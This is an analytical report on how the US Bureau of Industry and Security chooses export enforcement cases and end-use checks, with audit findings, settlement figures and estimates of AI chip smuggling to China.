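BIS probably already has some of the necessary data. The auditors could identify the Russia and Belarus checks because the case system labels them, and the same system holds leads and cases. If BIS labels those the same way, it could publish the number opened each year by destination without collecting new data. To answer this question, the figures would also need to separate AI chips from other exports to China and show whether BIS or another agency was leading each case.

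It is harder to find out how many hours staff spend on Russia and China, because the workload figures that BIS gave GAO do not show how long each activity takes. Time sheets that record hours by case would be the best evidence. Without them, BIS could ask a sample of agents and analysts to log their work for a few months, but chip cases are few and large enough that a short sample might miss them or include too many.

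Even complete time sheets would leave out the leads that nobody pursued. To find out whether Russia work has crowded out chip work, BIS would have to record which chip leads came in, how long each waited for an agent, and what the available agents were working on meanwhile.

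## How do agencies choose which cases to pursue?

Export Enforcement has more leads than its agents can work, so taking up one case usually means leaving another. Axelrod (2024), in *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks*, told an audience of trade lawyers that choosing investigations was "a zero-sum game". By his count, there were more than 32 million dual-use exports in 2021, and he had about 150 agents and 40 analysts to find the illegal ones. That is roughly 170,000 exports per person, nearly all of them presumably legal.

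BIS managers set priorities for agents and analysts, and BIS staff sort the violations that companies self-report. Prosecutors then decide which criminal cases to accept.

### Priorities by technology, buyer and use

BIS sets priorities by item, end user and end use. According to Axelrod, the items of greatest concern included advanced semiconductors, quantum computing and hypersonics. The end users included adversaries' armed forces and intelligence agencies, and the end uses included weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses. A case needs to match only one of these categories, so an ordinary electronic part counts if the buyer is a Russian missile maker.

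In fiscal year 2024 BIS began to measure how closely its work matched the priorities and to include this in every manager's annual performance plan. Axelrod reported that the share of cases in a priority category rose from 70 percent to more than 85 percent in a year, and that more than 95 percent of leads were in a priority category.

That is a surprisingly fast change for an office whose cases stay open so long. If a case lasts four and a half years on average, BIS replaces only about 22 percent of its caseload each year. If every new case had been a priority case and old cases had closed at random, the share of priority cases would have risen to about 77 percent. To reach 85 percent, managers would have had to close about half of their non-priority cases in one year.

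Agents may have shifted their effort towards priority cases. But the figure may cover only newly opened cases, or agents may have gone back to old files and recorded previously unnoted links to a priority. Managers had some reason to encourage these additions, because the measure counted towards their own appraisals.

The following year's convictions are a partial check. The list in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* includes the 28 firearms convictions and cases about stolen vehicles, unregistered pesticides and helicopter parts for the Philippines. These cases are hard to connect to Axelrod's examples of priorities, although Kurland had named firearms trafficking as one. But most of them probably began before the new measure, and convictions are a poor guide to the mix of open investigations.

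Staff also make choices before a lead exists. Axelrod said analysts had reviewed over 1,400 bank reports tagged with keywords for export evasion and had acted on more than 160, or about one in nine. Written priorities do not always guide this early work. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that most of the specialists it interviewed about choosing end-use checks did not know or use the targeting guidance. Its later audit of China checks, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), found five checks for which specialists had not opened the required leads, so managers had no leads from those checks to rank.

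Officials have also given different aims for prioritising cases. Axelrod wanted the biggest national security impact. In his February 2026 testimony Peters, his successor, instead stressed areas "likely to maximize deterrence". These aims can favour different cases. A large fine on a famous company may alarm thousands of compliance departments even if the goods mattered little to national security. Seizing a broker's stock of chips may stop a dangerous shipment but get little publicity. Peters cited corporate penalties and AI chip smuggling indictments in Texas and Florida as recent successes. He did not say which areas now received less attention.

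### The Disruptive Technology Strike Force

The Disruptive Technology Strike Force, created in February 2023, put some of these priorities into practice. It began with 14 federal prosecutors' offices in 12 metropolitan regions, according to the Justice Department's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*. By late 2024 it had teams in 17 locations, where prosecutors worked with agents from BIS, the FBI and HSI and with the Defense Department's criminal investigators. Analysts in Washington supported them.

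The main advantage for agents was probably early access to a prosecutor who wanted this kind of case. Without it, they can spend months on an investigation that prosecutors later turn down.

The Disruptive Technology Strike Force's target technologies included supercomputing, AI, advanced manufacturing equipment, quantum computing and biosciences, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Enforcement Strike Force Expands*. The law firm Steptoe's *Disruptive Technology Strike Force Year in Review* notes that the government never clearly defined "disruptive technologies". In practice the teams interpreted the term broadly, and their cases included military-grade electronics for Russia, stolen missile-detection blueprints for China and drone parts for Iran.

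Axelrod credited the strike force with 25 publicly charged cases by December 2024, 50% more than in the two years before it was formed. That is about one and a half cases per location. The increase is useful, but most of BIS's cases must have been handled outside the strike force.

The present status of the Disruptive Technology Strike Force is unclear. Neither the Justice Department nor the Commerce Department seems to have announced that its teams have disbanded, but Peters did not mention it in his testimony, and BIS left it out of its 2025 annual report. The Justice Department now marks Monaco's first-anniversary speech, *Deputy Attorney General Monaco Delivers Virtual Remarks at Disruptive Technology Strike Force*, as archived content, though departments often archive an earlier administration's pages. In August 2025 the Justice Department created a Trade Fraud Task Force to support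 the president's trade policy, as Mondaq's *2025 in Review* (2026) describes. The new task force may compete with the strike force for some of the same prosecutors. Joint investigations have continued. BIS worked with the FBI on Cadence and with HSI on Applied Materials, a maker of chipmaking equipment.

### Companies that report themselves

Companies report some violations to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) themselves, through voluntary self-disclosures. BIS first decides whether a disclosed violation is minor or potentially significant. It aims to resolve minor and technical violations within 60 days, with a warning letter or a letter saying it will take no action. For a potentially significant violation, BIS says it assigns an agent and an enforcement lawyer.

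BIS developed this system in three policy memos between 2022 and 2024 and wrote it into the regulations in September 2024, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Amends Voluntary Self Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024) explains. BIS meant the fast track to leave more staff time for serious violations. The same rule gave companies a reason to disclose significant violations, because BIS can now treat a failure to do so as grounds for a heavier penalty.

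Serious disclosures have increased, though the size of the rise depends on the period measured. JD Supra's *Commerce Department Updated its Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy for Export Controls Violations* reports an 80 percent rise in fiscal 2023. Axelrod reported a rise of nearly 70 percent in an 18-month comparison, and BIS reported nearly 30 percent in a 12-month comparison. BIS officials credit their disclosure policy. The Russia and chip controls of 2022 probably contributed too, because they added many rules that companies could violate.

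BIS procedure assigns an agent to every potentially significant disclosure, whereas a tip about, say, a Malaysian trading firm is not guaranteed one. As companies make more of these disclosures, corporate cases take up more of the office's time and leave less for tips. BIS may recover some of that time through the fast track, but it has not published the hours spent on either kind of disclosure. The growth in corporate work was partly deliberate, since BIS hired its first chief of corporate enforcement under Axelrod.

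The Justice Department decides separately whether to bring criminal charges. Federal prosecutors are generally supposed to bring charges only if they expect the admissible evidence to be enough for a conviction, and they can decline a case when a civil penalty would be adequate. Both considerations count against cases whose witnesses and records are in China.

Companies that report themselves now have a better chance of avoiding prosecution. In March 2026 the Justice Department issued its first department-wide policy on corporate crime, which covers everything except antitrust, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ National Security Division issues guidance on voluntary self-disclosures* (2026). It replaced a 2024 policy of the National Security Division, which oversees export cases. The division had offered less leniency because it regarded export and sanctions offences as uniquely serious, according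 to *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures* (Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van, 2026).

Previously, a company that qualified could expect a non-prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold off on charges if the company meets certain conditions. The expected outcome is now a declination, meaning prosecutors do not bring the case (Abrams, 2026, *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions*). BIS can still impose a fine. The change should make disclosure more attractive and leave more of the punishment to BIS's administrative cases.

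### A simple ranking model

Suppose an office ranks its possible cases by expected benefit per agent-month, where an agent-month is one agent's full-time work for a month. It starts at the top of the list and takes every case it still has time for. Each case gets this score:

score = (benefit if the case succeeds × chance of success) ÷ agent-months needed

All the numbers in this example are invented.

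| Possible case | Benefit if it succeeds | Chance of success | Agent-months | Expected benefit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that reports its own illegal sales | 40 | 90% | 6 | 36 | 6.0 |
| Gun smuggler caught at a port | 10 | 90% | 2 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Ring moving AI servers to China | 100 | 40% | 20 | 40 | 2.0 |
| Network buying electronics for Russia | 60 | 50% | 16 | 30 | 1.9 |

Breaking up the server ring would be worth two and a half times as much as the corporate case, but the corporate case scores three times as high because the company hands over its own records and probably wants to settle. Agents on the server case would have to trace shipments through several countries and might never be able to arrest the organisers.

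If the office has 24 agent-months, it takes the corporate case and the gun case first, which leaves 16. The server ring is next on the list but needs 20, so the office takes the Russia case instead. With four more agent-months, it would take the server ring and drop the Russia case. It would need 44 agent-months to take all four.

A staff shortage can therefore affect large cases most, even when they rank above some cases that agents pursue. A real office could spread the server case over two years, but some evidence would go stale and the ring would keep moving servers. The office could also split the work with HSI. If HSI took on half of the 20 agent-months, the case's score for BIS would double to 4.0, and BIS would have enough staff time to pursue it.

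The ranking depends heavily on how the office values a corporate penalty. The server ring would outrank the corporate case only if the ring's benefit were above 300 instead of 100. But suppose the company stopped its illegal sales years ago, so a penalty would only deter others. If that deterrence is worth 10 instead of 40, the corporate case scores 1.5 and falls to the bottom of the list.

There is no sign that BIS calculates scores like these, and agents can rarely know in advance how long a case will take. The model also assumes that senior officials do not change the ranking, but critics dispute this for some chip investigations. The model still reasonably describes the choice Axelrod and Peters said they faced.

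### The large settlements of 2025 and 2026

Four recent settlements offer a rough test of the model. Most of the figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*, and the figure for the Exyte penalty comes from Kharon (2026), a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks.

| Company | Settlement | Penalty ($ million) | Illegal sales ($ million) | Penalty as a multiple of sales | Years of violations |
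|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | July 2025 | 95.3 | 45.3 | 2.1 | 2015–2021 |
| Exyte | January 2026 | 1.5 | – | – | – |
| Applied Materials | February 2026 | 252 | 126 | 2.0 | 2021–2022 |
| Bosch | June 2026 | 36.2 | 72.4 | 0.5 | 2020–2024 |

The German company Bosch sold sensors and automotive software to Huawei and its affiliates without a licence, then disclosed the sales and cooperated. BIS said the sensors had a broad range of consumer uses, including in smartphones and cars. They seem much less strategically important than a shipment of AI servers, but Bosch still paid a $36 million penalty, equal to half the value of its illegal sales. Applied Materials paid twice the value of its illegal sales.

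All four companies were also easier to reach than a smuggling ring. They had businesses to protect and could pay, so BIS could settle with them without finding and arresting anyone abroad.

Self-disclosure does not explain the two largest penalties, however, which were against Cadence and Applied Materials. BIS mentioned no disclosure in its announcements of either case, and both investigations needed a partner agency. Cadence had sold to a Chinese military university under an alias. Applied Materials had sent equipment through South Korea for assembly before shipping it to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, mistakenly believing that US rules would then not apply. Neither case seems especially easy to investigate, so if they were high priorities, it was probably because of the expected benefit.

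Deterrence may have accounted for much of that benefit. Fisher-Owens, an export control lawyer whom Kharon interviewed, thought the Applied Materials penalty partly reflected a belief that big companies take little notice of small ones. BIS had made a point of mentioning the company's multibillion-dollar revenue in the settlement documents.

BIS's reasons for pursuing Exyte are less clear. It fined the company because its Chinese subsidiary had arranged to move goods within China to SMIC, apparently without realising that such transfers could need an American licence. Solventum and Coastal PVA each settled for a little over $1.5 million that spring. Coastal sold brushes used in chipmaking and had no formal export compliance policy. These penalties are too small to suggest that BIS was only seeking the largest fines. It may have chosen the cases because they would take little time, or to warn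 other companies about rules they often misunderstand. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) similarly describes BIS as pursuing flawed legal interpretations and weak compliance as well as deliberate evasion.

Agents have also pursued chip smugglers. In one case, a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty and the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. With suspects and goods inside the United States, the chance of success was presumably much higher than the 40 percent in the invented example.

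Revenue is the easiest benefit to count, and Peters used it to argue for a larger budget. He told Congress that in fiscal 2025 Export Enforcement's $87 million budget had produced $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution. But according to the case lists in the annual report, nearly nine-tenths of this money came from Cadence and a fraud case about helicopter parts for the Philippines. The helicopter case accounted for $70 million of the forfeitures. The total counts some of the Cadence money twice, because BIS suspended half of its penalty until the company paid its criminal penalty. An office that ranked cases by revenue might put the helicopter case near the top, although it has no obvious connection to any of Axelrod's priorities.

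None of this proves that BIS prefers corporate cases. If it opened equal numbers of corporate and smuggling cases, the published results could still look much the same, because companies tend to settle and smugglers abroad are hard to bring to court. Only records of staff time and unpursued leads, which are missing, could show whether BIS chooses more corporate cases or just succeeds in more of them.

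### Old cases and new priorities

Penalties are also a poor guide to an office's current choices, because cases usually take four to five years. Only seven of BIS's 290 Russia and Belarus cases from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 had closed when the inspector general's auditors examined them. That was too few to assess how well BIS prosecuted such violations, so the auditors dropped that part of the audit. At the usual pace, the remaining cases should finish between late 2025 and autumn 2028. A case opened when the AI chip controls took effect in October 2022 would typically finish between October 2026 and October 2027.

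The BIS annual report credits the Trump administration with raising civil and criminal penalties from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. According to Torres Trade Law (2026), Kessler said administrative penalties had already doubled again in 2026. But if the Cadence case took the usual amount of time, it began in 2020 or 2021. Applied Materials made its illegal shipments in 2021 and 2022, so that investigation probably also began under an earlier administration.

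Other people probably chose these cases, but current officials decided how much to demand, and in the Applied Materials case they took the legal maximum. The size of the penalties therefore reflects present policy. However, 2024 was an unusually quiet year, which makes 2025 look stronger by comparison. In 2023, BIS imposed a $300 million penalty on Seagate for selling hard drives to Huawei, nearly three times its total administrative penalties in 2025.

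Bosch's case may have moved faster. The company settled 21 months after its last violation, which was in September 2024. If self-disclosed cases generally finish sooner, they will make up a larger share of the cases resolved each year than of the cases still open.

Axelrod's managers began tracking priorities in fiscal 2024, and the effects of those priorities should mostly appear in cases completed in 2028 and 2029. The effects of any change Peters made in 2025 should mostly appear around 2029 and 2030. Indictments come well before sentencing, so they should show changes earlier. BIS counted 162 indictments in 2025, up from 112 in 2024, but did not say how many involved AI chips.

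## How many exports are checked abroad, and how are the checks chosen?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. If dual-use exports are still close to the 32 million that Axelrod counted for 2021, BIS checks roughly one export in 17,000. Specialists in Washington choose which shipments to check, and auditors found that these specialists had no common method.

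Nearly all of the checks come too late to stop a shipment. In 2025, only 54 were pre-licence checks, in which an officer finds out whether a buyer is genuine before the goods leave. The other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications, in which an officer goes to see what happened to goods already delivered.

### From a shipping record to a rating

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General divides the process into five steps: targeting, scheduling, inspection, documentation and reporting. In the Malaysian example, a specialist in the Office of Enforcement Analysis would have to find the server sale among the shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports, then get a supervisor to approve a check. The specialist would notify the Malaysian government, the trading firm or both, so the firm may know about the visit in advance. An export control officer would arrange the visit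 through the embassy.

At the inspection, the officer asks to see the servers, collects evidence such as photographs and invoices, and recommends a rating. "Favourable" means the buyer is using the goods as the licence and the rules allow. "Unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the firm refused to cooperate or was not at its address. The specialist then records the result in BIS's case system, and a supervisor decides the final rating.

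The last step depends on the rating. A favourable check needs no further action. After an unfavourable check, the specialist has to put the buyer on the internal watch list and make sure investigators have a lead. An unverified buyer also goes on the watch list, and the specialist can nominate it for the Unverified List, a public list of foreign parties that BIS could not confirm as legitimate. Exports to listed parties face extra restrictions.

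A favourable rating does not rule out later diversion, since the servers could leave the building a week after the visit. Officers also check intermediaries, and GAO points out that a check on a freight forwarder may confirm that it passed the goods on properly without establishing where they ended up.

### What the Russia checks found

In May 2026 the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General published its audit of checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. BIS was refusing licences for high-risk goods to both countries, so specialists mostly looked for shipments that might reach Russia or Belarus through other countries.

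| Fiscal year | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified | Total | Share not favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 | 18% |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 | 20% |
| Both years | 544 | 38 | 94 | 676 | 20% |

BIS nearly tripled the number of checks in fiscal 2023, and the share with a bad result did not fall. If the specialists had been running out of suspicious buyers to visit, that share should have fallen, so even more visits would probably have found more violations. The 2022 share is probably a little low for comparison, though, because the main Russia controls began almost five months into that fiscal year and smugglers needed time to set up new routes.

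BIS told the auditors that the "almost 20 percent" of checks with a bad result showed the program was effective. But officers found signs of a violation in only 38 of the 676 checks, about 6 percent. The other bad results were visits that officers could not complete. A company missing from its address may be a front for smugglers, or it may have moved.

Twenty percent is not unusually high either. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reports that about a quarter of all BIS checks end as unfavourable or unverified. The State Department runs a separate programme for weapons exports, and slightly under a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. The programmes cover different goods, so the State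 Department's higher rate doesn't show that it chooses its checks better.

The auditors' total of 676 checks is uncertain. BIS told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that it had made 1,304 checks related to Russian diversion in the same two years. The auditors counted only checks that the case system listed as mainly about Russia or Belarus, while BIS may have included visits with more than one purpose. Using the BIS figure raises Russia's share of all checks from the 23 percent given earlier to about 44 percent.

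The auditors interviewed supervisors and the eight specialists who had chosen the checks, and reviewed 157 of the 676 files. They read all 132 files with a bad result but only 25 of the 544 favourable ones, which they picked by judgement rather than at random. The audit is therefore good evidence of how BIS handled bad results, but weak evidence of how often officers gave a favourable rating to a buyer who was breaking the rules.

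### How specialists choose

The evidence is somewhat weak for the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's finding that most specialists did not know or use the yearly targeting guidance. Most of the eight specialists did not say in their interviews whether they used it, and the audit mentions only one who said they were unfamiliar with it. Some may have followed the guidance's priorities without consulting it.

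The evidence that the specialists worked in different ways is stronger. One searched transactions from the previous 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. Some looked up whether a buyer had a history of violations, but others did not mention doing so consistently. None carried out a risk assessment for their region or kept records of their analysis, so a supervisor could not reconstruct why a specialist had chosen one shipment over another.

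The guidance was also scattered. Specialists learned of new rules, including the October 2022 controls on AI chips, by email and received some updated priorities as printed lists. Supervisors said they reviewed entries in the case system for accuracy, but did not mention reviewing whether the chosen checks matched BIS's priorities.

The software slowed the search for shipments to check. BIS had built its case system to track leads and investigations, and the system could not combine data from several sources or suggest which shipments to check. Specialists had to compare exports across separate systems and copy the details by hand. Some new specialists lacked the clearance to search certain systems, so they worked from spreadsheets that colleagues had prepared.

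Even with automatic matching, someone would have to review each possible match. An earlier audit by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures Impede Efforts* (2020), compared export records with BIS's lists of restricted parties and found more than 1,300 possible matches by name and country. BIS reviewed 40 of them. It took no further action on 39 because the addresses differed, although a different address does not prove that the buyer is a different company. BIS already knew about the remaining match.

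### Missing files and late follow-up

The case system lacked shipping records or other evidence for 111 of the 157 checks that the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed. When the auditors asked, specialists produced additional documents for 79 of them. For seven checks, they could find nothing, not even the officer's report of the visit. Much of this was poor filing, and BIS's guidance required only the visit report in the system. But as a result, supervisors sometimes decided ratings without seeing the supporting photographs or invoices.

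The delays in updating the watch list were more serious, because they let suspect buyers escape closer screening. BIS says staff should add a buyer within days of closing a check, but the slowest entry took 706 days. Staff never added 15 unverified parties and added another 19 only after the auditors asked about them, so without the audit more than a third of the 94 would have been missing from the list.

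The figures only partly fit BIS's explanation that staff had too much work. Staff promptly added 4 of the 29 unverified parties in 2022 (14 percent) and 22 of 65 in 2023 (34 percent), so they added a larger share promptly in the year when they had more than twice as many to add, though they may still have been working through a backlog. BIS was also slow to use the public Unverified List, adding none of the 29 parties from 2022 and eight of the 65 from 2023. Specialists told the auditors that they should have nominated the parties in another 19 checks.

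Checks in China and Hong Kong had similar problems. In its June 2026 audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General examined 642 post-shipment checks that BIS had approved there between fiscal 2020 and 2024, and found 99 still open. Nobody had carried out 23 of these, which covered goods worth $1.75 million. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. BIS managers learned of this only from the audit. A supervisor partly blamed the case system, which sends no alerts, so staff have to open each record to see whether it is overdue.

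BIS accepted the China audit's recommendations but rejected its conclusion that enforcement there was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. It also blamed the previous administration for weaknesses. Most of the open checks do date from that administration, but the period audited began under the first Trump administration.

### Eleven officers and one analyst

BIS told the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General that in 2022 and 2023 it had 11 export control officers and one analyst in 10 locations abroad, three of which it set up in 2022. The officers worked in Germany, Finland, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, India, Singapore, Taiwan, Hong Kong and mainland China, and the analyst worked in Canada. Each officer covered the surrounding region, but most of Africa and the Western Hemisphere had no officer.

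If these officers made 88 percent of the 1,509 checks in 2023, as they did in 2025, each made about 120 that year, or two to three a week. This is a heavier workload than it sounds because they often have to travel to another country for a visit. They also work with foreign governments and run events for companies, which the four officers GAO interviewed described as primary functions of their job.

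BIS covers the remaining countries mainly through its Sentinel programme, which sends pairs of special agents from the United States. A pair can make 25 to 30 expedited checks in a week, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, or about as many as a resident officer makes in three months. But the trips take agents away from their investigations. A two-week trip uses four weeks of agents' time, not counting preparation. Agents who fly in also know less about local business than resident officers do. BIS has no separate budget for these trips, and agents visit a country outside the officers' regions only every two to three years.

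Public reports had identified companies in Armenia and Georgia that helped Russia obtain American chips. Four large American chipmakers exported nearly 12 times as much to Armenia in 2023 as in 2021. Yet BIS made only five Russia-related checks in Armenia in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and none in Georgia. The subcommittee attributed this to a lack of resources. That is probably right in general, but a single Sentinel team could have made five times as many checks in Armenia in a week. BIS's choice of where to send its teams therefore mattered too.

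When neither an officer nor a Sentinel team is available, BIS asks diplomats for help. Some work for the Commerce Department's trade promotion arm, which helps American companies sell abroad. GAO found that these trade officers made 14 checks on exports of firearms and related items between fiscal 2021 and 2023. In 11 of the 14, the officer who made the check was also responsible for recruiting foreign buyers to attend an American gun trade show. At least twice, local embassy employees did firearms checks on their own, which BIS policy forbids except in extraordinary circumstances. A shortage of officers can therefore make checks less reliable as well as less frequent.

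The number of officers also limits how far BIS can change its priorities. It made about 1,480 checks in 2022 and 1,509 in 2023. If the auditors and GAO counted checks the same way, the total hardly rose, so the 328 extra Russia checks must have replaced about 300 checks on other exports.

Over the longer period from 2013 to 2023, the annual number of checks grew almost as fast as licence applications, by 46 percent compared with 53 percent, according to GAO. Most of the increase in checks came after 2017. BIS made only 1,089 checks that year, hardly more than in 2013, according to the 2020 audit.

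### The dispute over "less than 1 percent"

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General wrote that BIS checks less than 1 percent of the items exported each year, which gives no assurance that the checks are reducing the threat. BIS objected that the vast majority of American exports are outside its jurisdiction, and that many others, such as farm products, pose too little risk to justify a visit.

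BIS is right that total exports are a poor basis for comparison. Its point about jurisdiction is less convincing, because the EAR cover most commercial goods that no other agency regulates. By Axelrod's count of dual-use exports, BIS checked about 0.005 percent of them in 2023, so "less than 1 percent" makes the coverage sound much higher than it was.

The share of exports checked is similarly small for China. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General counted 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong over five years. There was one post-shipment check for about every 14,600 of them. The annual rate ranged from 0.003 percent in 2022 to 0.0125 percent in 2023. Most of these exports were presumably harmless too. Checks on AI chip buyers are a separate question, because a few large shipments can matter more than thousands of small ones.

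Checking a low share of exports can still be useful if the checks are chosen well. Suppose one in every 1,000 exports were illegal. If BIS chose 676 exports at random, it would probably find one violation or none. The Russia checks found signs of a violation in 38 cases, so the specialists probably chose far better than chance, despite their inconsistent methods. But nobody checked a random sample of the exports they passed over, so it is unclear from these results how many violations they missed.

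Judging whether BIS makes enough checks requires knowing how many shipments are high-risk. The auditors asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, saying the number depends on each administration's priorities and on whether officers can get access to buyers. It added that an arbitrary target would encourage staff to rush.

The worry about rushing is reasonable, since an officer with a quota could fill it with easy visits to well-known companies. But the auditors had asked for an assessment of risk, and they pointed out that BIS already sets targets for end-use checks in its annual performance plan. A federal performance goal, *Protect U.S. Critical and Emerging Technology*, which named Kurland as one of its leaders, also committed BIS to increasing the number of checks by September 2025. GAO also found that BIS had not assessed how many officers it needed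 to cover the world. Without these assessments, BIS cannot show how many more officers it needs.

### Which failures would more staff fix?

More officers would clearly help in places like Georgia, where better targeting is no use if nobody can make the visit. More specialists would probably have shortened the delays in updating the watch list. Hiring would do much less to fix missing procedures, scattered files and inconsistent search periods, and without common instructions, each new specialist might use a different method.

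The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's 2020 audit is the best evidence that workload was not the main cause of these problems. It covered fiscal 2015 to 2017, before the invasion of Ukraine and the AI chip controls. The auditors interviewed six of the seven specialists, who used different methods and searched back anywhere from one month to three years. The reasons the specialists recorded for opening a check matched the targeting criteria at most 66 percent of the time. Sentinel teams submitted 10 of 39 trip reports within the 30-day deadline. The auditors also found 27 checks still open after the visit, two of them since fiscal 2012, although the government generally has five years to bring a case.

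BIS agreed at the time to write standard procedures. In their 2026 audit, the auditors found that the resulting guides explained how to enter data but not how to find a high-risk shipment.

BIS supervisors blamed staff turnover for the lapse over the Hong Kong company. Turnover and poor procedures can make each other worse. Departing specialists take their search methods with them, and the auditors had already warned in 2020 that a replacement would have no written guidance. Better pay or more hiring might reduce departures, and written procedures would limit the damage from each one.

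BIS guidance allows 14 days from the request to carry out a pre-licence check and 60 days for a post-shipment check. GAO found that the checks took an average of 159 and 91 days, respectively, from opening to closing. These averages are not directly comparable with the time limits because they also include paperwork and the supervisor's review. The case system does not record when the officer received the request, made the visit or submitted the report, so BIS cannot readily tell whether some delays occur because it has too few officers or because finished reports are waiting for a supervisor.

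BIS argued that the audit of the Russia checks ignored its limited resources. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General replied that scarce staff make it more important to choose checks by risk. Suppose officers find five violations in 100 visits. To find ten, BIS could make twice as many visits, which would take roughly twice as many officers, or it could choose the 100 visits better. Nobody knows how much better the choices could be, because BIS has not kept the records needed to compare one specialist's method with another's.

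## How much AI chip smuggling does enforcement reach?

American prosecutors have brought charges over roughly $3 billion of AI chips and servers that smugglers allegedly sent or tried to send to China by the end of 2025. That is probably about a quarter of all AI chip smuggling to China in that period, but the share could be as low as 3 percent or as high as half. A single case accounts for most of the $3 billion, and agents seized only a small part of the goods.

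### Why chips strain a small staff

Smugglers can make a lot of money from very few shipments of AI chips. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes one order of 27 restricted servers for about $7.6 million, or some $280,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion buys only about 9,000 servers, which BIS's specialists would have to find among tens of millions of exports a year.

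Smugglers' profits can exceed the enforcement budget. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security put smugglers' likely profits from three deals uncovered by journalists at $140 million, and the annual enforcement budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) at $55 million. BIS's own figure for Export Enforcement in 2024 was $86 million, still well below those profits.

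The chips also tend to pass through several countries. In the Super Micro case, the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that the company often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to a Southeast Asian buyer, which sent them on to China in unmarked boxes. For each extra stop, agents need another set of records and another government's help.

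An inspector learns little from the outside of a server. Prosecutors allege that the Super Micro defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas before an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, and later reused some for a Commerce Department inspection. An export control officer who only counted machines might give such a warehouse a favourable rating. Opening the servers or switching them on would be a better test, but it takes longer and may require a technical specialist.

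Chinese companies can also rent computing power from data centres outside China. This was generally legal until November 2026. An officer could therefore find every server in its proper place in Malaysia while a Chinese company was legally using all of them.

### How many chips reach China illegally?

Estimates of AI chip smuggling have risen sharply since the controls began. CNAS (2023) expected that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if BIS's enforcement funding stayed about the same. In 2025, CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

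The 2025 estimate comes from a model that extrapolates from known cases. It covers shell companies that buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers, and cloud companies that buy large numbers directly and send some to China. The researchers ran it many times with different values for uncertain quantities, such as order size, to get a range of outcomes. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 Nvidia H100s. They warned that sellers' claims about stock were probably unreliable.

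The most detailed later estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. It estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The number of physical chips is lower, at around 466,000, because newer chips are much more powerful than the H100.

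Epoch estimated the total in two ways. To estimate how many chips left legitimate supply chains, it listed the alleged cases, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that figure to account for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, then scaled the result up for undetected smuggling. This gave a median estimate of 530,000.

Epoch estimated the Chinese side of the market by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell. Reporters had found dozens of dealers, and Epoch allowed for 38 to 150 in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025. It assumed that each dealer sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, with a higher ceiling for the months in 2025 when the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, needed a licence. After an adjustment for chips that bypass the dealers, the median estimate was 700,000 chips.

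| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| CNAS for 2024 plus ChinaTalk for 2025 | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch took much of its dealer model from CNAS. All three also rely on the same few newspaper investigations.

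Trade statistics provide a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Chinese law does not forbid the sale of these chips, so importers there have less reason to hide them. Two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, for example because one records where a product was made and the other where it last changed ships, but a $3.2 billion gap in one product is hard to dismiss.

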